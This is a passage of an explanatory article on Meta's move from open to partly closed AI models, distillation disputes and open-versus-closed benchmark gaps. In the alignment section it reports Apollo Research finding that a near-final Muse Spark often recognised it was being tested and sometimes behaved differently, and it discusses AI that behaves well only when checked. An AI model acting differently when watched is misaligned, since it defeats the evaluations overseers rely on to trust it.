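By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intended to keep closed. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). In November Meta added Muse Ember, a cheap model for routine work, available through the paid interface at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, Meta, 2026). The announcement mentions no downloadable version.

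### From the 2024 letter to the 2026 essay

| Subject | July 2024 letter | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta will open | Each new generation of Llama, soon to be the industry's most advanced | "Some open source models" |
| How people get AI | By downloading and adapting models | Mostly through personal agents that Meta runs, with free and paid use |
| Basis of safety | A balance of power, with large actors checking small ones | A balance of power, now also among people's agents and among AI labs |
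| Competition with China | Closed weights would not stop Chinese spies | Keep export controls on chips, build faster, avoid delaying American models |
| Who judges a release | Meta | Meta's board approves the safety criteria and reviews each release |
| Role of government | Can outmatch wrongdoers with more computing power | Also receives unfinished models early, to find and fix weaknesses |
| Distillation | A benefit that Llama offers developers | A general freedom that US policy should protect |

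Zuckerberg has kept his main idea, that many people with strong AI will check each other better than a few trusted institutions would. For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. However, while having strong AI meant possessing the weights in 2024, in 2026 it mostly means having an account with Meta or another provider.

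He also now draws a different conclusion from how quickly competitors catch up. In 2024 he argued that Meta could safely give Llama away because no single model would provide a lasting lead. In the essay he still thinks leads are short, with innovations copied within months, but he calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If so, Meta would lose a lot by giving away its best model as soon as it is ready. It would lose much less by releasing an older one, which is roughly what it has done since.

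The board's role is new, as in 2024 Zuckerberg named no one outside management who would judge a release. In the essay he says that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. But he controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace its directors, and he does not say plainly that the board could stop a release against his wishes. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said the model had met the thresholds in the company's safety framework but did not mention the board.

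Zuckerberg wants the leading labs to give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. With these and technical staff lent by the labs, officials could repair critical systems before the finished model reaches the public. He prefers this to a fixed review period because he thinks even a month's delay could end America's lead. But a model often gains much of its skill at long tasks late in training, so an early checkpoint may understate what the finished model can do. Sharing checkpoints also creates more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

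### The case for the essay and the case against

Supporters can point out that if superintelligence is too dangerous to spread, someone still has to hold it, and a lab that asks to be trusted with it offers no check on itself. Zuckerberg is also right that people's values conflict too much for any single system to serve everyone. He has some practical evidence on security as well. The essay cites Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which had recently relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Meta also released model weights after the essay. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, welcomed Muse Spark Open under the line "US open weights are back!"

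Critics can answer that an agent on Meta's servers gives its user power only as long as Meta allows it. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta cannot look into, and agents that follow the user's values instead of the company's. But in 2024 he warned developers against suppliers who could alter a model or stop serving it. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta reserves those same rights over its paid interface and may change or remove features, or end a customer's access, without notice. Open weights would meet this objection, but Zuckerberg promises in the essay to release them for only some models.

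On biological weapons, Zuckerberg notes that attackers have rarely used the means they already had, and proposes to change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This plan is reasonable for a model on a company's servers but poor for open weights, because a company can't recall released weights after the first harmful example appears.

His account of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a similar weakness. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, since people won't adopt agents they don't trust. But people might trust a system that behaves well only when they can check it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that an almost final version of Meta's own model, Muse Spark, recognised tests more often than any other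 model Apollo had observed. Meta found initial evidence that this changed the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release it.

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the theory. An AI system that improves its own efficiency a hundredfold could have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, which would end the balance. He suggests that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time, and that they should reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals. The timing is only a hope, and reserving that computing power would require each lab to hold back in a race where, by his own account, holding back puts a lab at a disadvantage.

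### May anyone learn from a rival's model?

In the essay, Zuckerberg asks US policymakers to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Applied to distillation, this means developers may train a model on any answers they can see from another model. Engineers study competitors' products, and writers learn from other people's books. AI companies are also badly placed to object, since they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's text, often without asking. Zuckerberg adds that the open ecosystem depends on models learning from each other, and that America cannot lead it if only American labs hold back.

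The first objection to distilling a provider's model is that the provider hasn't consented. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* contrasts a customer of an AI service with someone who buys a product and takes it apart. The buyer owns the product, but the customer has only a licence to use the answers on stated conditions, and every major provider forbids using them to build a competing model. On this view, knowingly breaking such a promise forfeits the legal protection for reverse engineering, and bypassing technical controls makes it worse. Anthropic's *Can I use my outputs to train an AI model* adds that a model trained on Claude's answers may lack Claude's safeguards, and that its maker has used Anthropic's investment to compete with Anthropic.

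The safety reason is a good one for a capable model, but it applies equally to one trained without a teacher. The investment reason is stronger, because a developer whose rivals cheaply copy a new ability has less reason to pay for the next one. It is doubtful that the contracts can prevent this copying. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that users regularly break such terms, and doubt that the terms are enforceable, largely because copyright may not cover a model's weights or outputs.

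Meta's own terms don't follow Zuckerberg's principle. Customers of the paid interface may not use Muse's outputs to train or distil a competing model without Meta's written permission. According to ConductAtlas, Meta widened this ban on 5 August 2026, five days before the essay, to cover other competing products and services as well. But Meta may train its own models on what customers in its discounted tier send and receive.

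The downloadable models have different terms. Glimmer's Apache licence places no limit on what people do with its outputs. Llama's licences still permit distillation with attribution, as Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms. Meta did not say in its announcement of Muse Spark Open whether that model's licence allows distillation.

Zuckerberg could reply that he was writing about what the law should permit, and that a company may still set stricter terms for its customers. That position is consistent, but the principle would then have little practical effect on closed models, because their owners all set stricter terms. It would mainly protect learning from open models, including Chinese ones, which Bloomberg had reported Meta was doing.

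### Why did Meta close its best model?

Zuckerberg replaced the team because Llama 4 was weak. The failure probably affected Meta's position on openness indirectly, because the new leaders had not built Llama and were willing to consider a closed model within weeks of arriving. Llama 4's weakness alone doesn't explain the secrecy, since a company with a mediocre model has little to sell and so loses little by giving it away.

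Much of the gap between Llama 4 and Glimmer was the time Meta needed to build a new lab. Meta said that it spent nine months rebuilding its system for the first stage of training, and that it could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. The lab had no finished model to release until Muse Spark in April 2026. After that, it still took four months to release any weights and six to release a large model's weights.

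Safety may explain part of that delay. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judges the risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", partly because of safeguards around the model, which someone with the weights could leave out. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open also fits this explanation. But in April Meta also reported that Spark lacked the autonomous abilities needed for the company's worst-case scenarios in cybersecurity and loss of control, so the danger can't have seemed extreme.

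Zuckerberg's remarks to investors in July 2025 directly support the idea that Meta feared helping rivals. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already made Llama part of its own product line by releasing versions it had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Zuckerberg had invited this kind of use in 2024, and it became a problem for Meta only when the company wanted to sell something that a competitor could undercut.

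Revenue is the remaining explanation, and it best fits the later decisions. Meta opened a paid interface, put commercial limits on its large open model and kept its strongest model for itself. In October it added terms for customers who use Muse through other companies' cloud platforms, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

Muse Ember, the most telling case, scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Lambert gives Mistral's Large 4 a score of 38 and ranks Muse Spark Open above Large 4. If the scores are comparable, Ember is less capable overall than Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta had already released, and it is hard to see what danger Meta would avoid by keeping Ember closed. But Ember is cheap to run and useful to businesses, so other hosts could easily undercut Meta's prices if they had the weights.

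## Have open models matched closed ones, as Meta predicted?

In 2024, Zuckerberg predicted that open models in general would catch up with closed ones, that Meta's own models would become the industry's most advanced from 2025, and that most developers would switch to open models. Meta's open models have not led the industry at any point since. Open models as a group have come close but remain months behind, and the gap is wider on tests that their developers could not prepare for. Developers use open models heavily in at least one large marketplace, but that is far from enough to show that most have switched.

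### Points and months

People measure the gap between open and closed models in two ways. One is the difference between the best open model's score and the best closed model's score on the same test on the same day. The other is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that equals it.

Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, it scored about the same on Artificial Analysis' index as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in early March. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind. It was also nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the strongest closed model. The lag in months measures how long someone must wait to download a model with a given ability, while the gap in points measures how much quality a customer would give up by choosing an open model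 today.

The lag in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions if the pace of progress changes. Closed models had gained those nine points in roughly 3.4 months, or about 2.6 points a month. If they sped up to five points a month, and Z.ai's next model matched a closed one released three months before it, the lag would fall from 3.4 months to 3, but the gap would grow from 9 points to 15. Zuckerberg could then correctly say that open models were catching up, while a critic could correctly say that they were falling behind.

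### The lag since Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best closed models when it came out in July 2024. In Meta's launch figures, it scored 88.6 on MMLU, against 88.7 for GPT-4o. It was further behind on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 51.1 against 59.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Open models then fell further behind. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* records this as the longest lag and 2.2 months as the shortest, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

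Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale and averages open models' lag behind closed ones over several months, so its estimates depend less on any one release. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about seven points, which was similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or eight points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since the scores themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7, for example, with an uncertainty range of 149.0 to 159.7, which is wider than the average gap.

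Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on close copies of them, deliberately or by accident. Closed developers can do this too, but the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open models have benefited more from it, so public benchmarks probably understate how far behind they are.

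In the same analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, only weeks after the longest lag in the other series. The choice of tests explains some of the conflict, but R1 was also DeepSeek's first major model trained to reason at length before answering, and one such release can shorten the lag by months.

The lag is also longer for specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 is the best open model, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

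Trend lines have predicted the gap poorly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), by the AI services company Doubleword, extended one in mid-2026 and found that open models would catch up with closed ones on about 3 December. Doubleword was half joking, and warned that the line rested on a single benchmark. In late November the best open model was still clearly behind.

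### The rankings in late 2026

Open models came closest to first place in July. In April the best of them had scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 60 for GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored 57 and ranked third, three points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

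An open model that nearly matches the closed ones is no longer necessarily much cheaper. Moonshot relied on size to get Kimi K3 this close, giving it 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, which was about half the cost of Claude Opus 4.8 but close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and far above DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.04.

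Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder. It added private tests in September to prevent gaming, and the version it introduced in October relies mostly on private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to Raschka (2026), that version weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. The figures below are therefore not comparable with those from July.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Current score |
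|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta (US) | Closed | 37 |
| Hy4 | Tencent (China) | Open | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | Open | 31 |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Meta (US) | Closed | 31 (estimate) |
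| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | Open | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | Open | 18 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | Open | 6 |

The open models' scores, apart from Glimmer's, come from Artificial Analysis' late-November comparison, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and belongs to a model Anthropic released in September. Its successor, Fable 5.2, now ranks first, and Artificial Analysis (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The gap between the best closed and best open models is therefore at least four points. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores far above the next open model, so only one company currently has an open model close to the frontier.

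Meta's closed models haven't led either, though one came close. Muse Spark 1.3 ranked behind only Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 when it came out in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Less than three months later, it trailed an open-weight model by nine points.

Public rankings probably understate the gap, because they leave out models that companies have built but not released. Meta, for instance, at first offered the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 only to selected partners. Open developers also hold models back. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's paid interface before its weights were available. Alibaba, better known for open models, kept its Qwen3.7-Max closed. But the closed companies have more computing power, so they are likely to have more unreleased models.

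### Is Muse Spark Open the best American open model?

Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date" when it released the weights on 15 October. It also said the model rivalled leading Chinese models and sometimes beat them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

The claim about American models was probably true that day. Muse Spark Open does not appear in Artificial Analysis' November comparison, but its score can be estimated. It is probably version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta had promised to open, because the name of the picture file on Meta's launch page includes that version number. On the current index, the original Muse Spark has an estimated score of 31, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives version 1.3 a 37. Version 1.2 came between them, so the open model should score in the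 low or middle thirties, unless the extra safety training lowered its score. That would put it above Reflection's Beam 1.0, which scores 18, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 14.

It is less clear whether that is still true. Inkling 2 Small, at 31, may be about as good. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. None of these results compares Ergo with Muse Spark Open.

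The word "US" is an important qualifier in Meta's phrase. An estimate in the thirties would put Muse Spark Open level with models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but around ten points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched eight days later. On a second measure of general ability, all twelve models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* are Chinese. Meta's model has the practical advantage of being smaller. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for the two desktop computers that can run Muse Spark Open.

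### How far does Muse Glimmer reach?

In August, Glimmer looked like a success for distillation. It scored 35, well below the 57 of the closed Muse Spark 1.2, but Artificial Analysis noted that it effectively matched Kimi K2.5, an open model with 33 times as many parameters. Glimmer did especially well at using tools to handle customer service for a simulated bank, solving 24% of the tasks, while similar models solved 17% or 18%.

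Glimmer scores 6 on Artificial Analysis's current index, against 50 for Claude Fable 5.1. The newer tests involve more long pieces of professional work, which were already Glimmer's weakness. In August it was rated 953 on a test of realistic office tasks, below the human baseline of 1,000 and well below the 1,141 of Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. Glimmer also gave wrong answers to 82% of the factual questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer, compared with 49% for Qwen.

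Size explains only part of this, since the newer Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. Glimmer's results suggest that such estimates depend heavily on the test, and that a small model can look much closer to the frontier on short questions than on work that takes a day.

### How much of the catching up depends on closed models?

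Open developers can hardly replace closed models if they train mainly on those models' answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026), but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. It is standard, but that doesn't address whether the companies broke their terms of access.

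Nothing in distillation favours better answers than the teacher's, which is a good reason to think that a student model will follow its teacher without overtaking it. An outsider usually sees only the text of a closed model's answers, not its logits, and so learns less from each one. The outsider also can't begin until the closed model is on sale, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. Together, these limits would produce a steady lag of a few months, which is roughly what Epoch AI found. But having less computing power would also produce a steady lag, so the finding can't show whether distillation is the cause.

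Open developers also make advances that they could not get by copying other models. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a model for solving a task that no teacher model could have solved. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, trained its first open model, Inkling, on examples from other open models, including Kimi K2.5. It then used most of the computing power for that stage on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to Raschka. Kimi K3 scored a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in July, which would be surprising if it had only imitated Opus, although a model trained on the output of several others could combine their strengths. To build K3, Moonshot also had to train a network almost three times as large as its last one.

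Distillation probably shortens the lag but doesn't account for all of the progress. Closed companies could test this by blocking distillation effectively. If the US official is right, the lag should then grow quickly. American open models might be affected too, because Inkling learnt from a Chinese model whose maker is accused of learning from American ones.

### What do developers use?

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's forecast about developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can choose among hundreds of models. In July 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens each week were all open-weight models from Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

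OpenRouter is not a representative sample. Its customers are people who want to compare models and prices. Its figures omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open models on their own machines, so they undercount the use of both closed and open models. Tokens also measure the volume of work rather than the number of developers, and cheap models attract bulk jobs. At July's prices, a customer could run 45 tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro for the cost of one on Claude Opus 4.8.

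Closed models look much stronger when measured by revenue. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and attribute its rapid growth to coding and agentic work. They argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks customers pay Anthropic for. If so, serious competition for that work began only in mid-2026, two years after Zuckerberg called Llama 3.1 the turning point.

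Meta has gained little from the shift so far. Three companies sell access to Glimmer, compared with ten for Qwen3.8 27B, though these figures leave out people who run either model at home.
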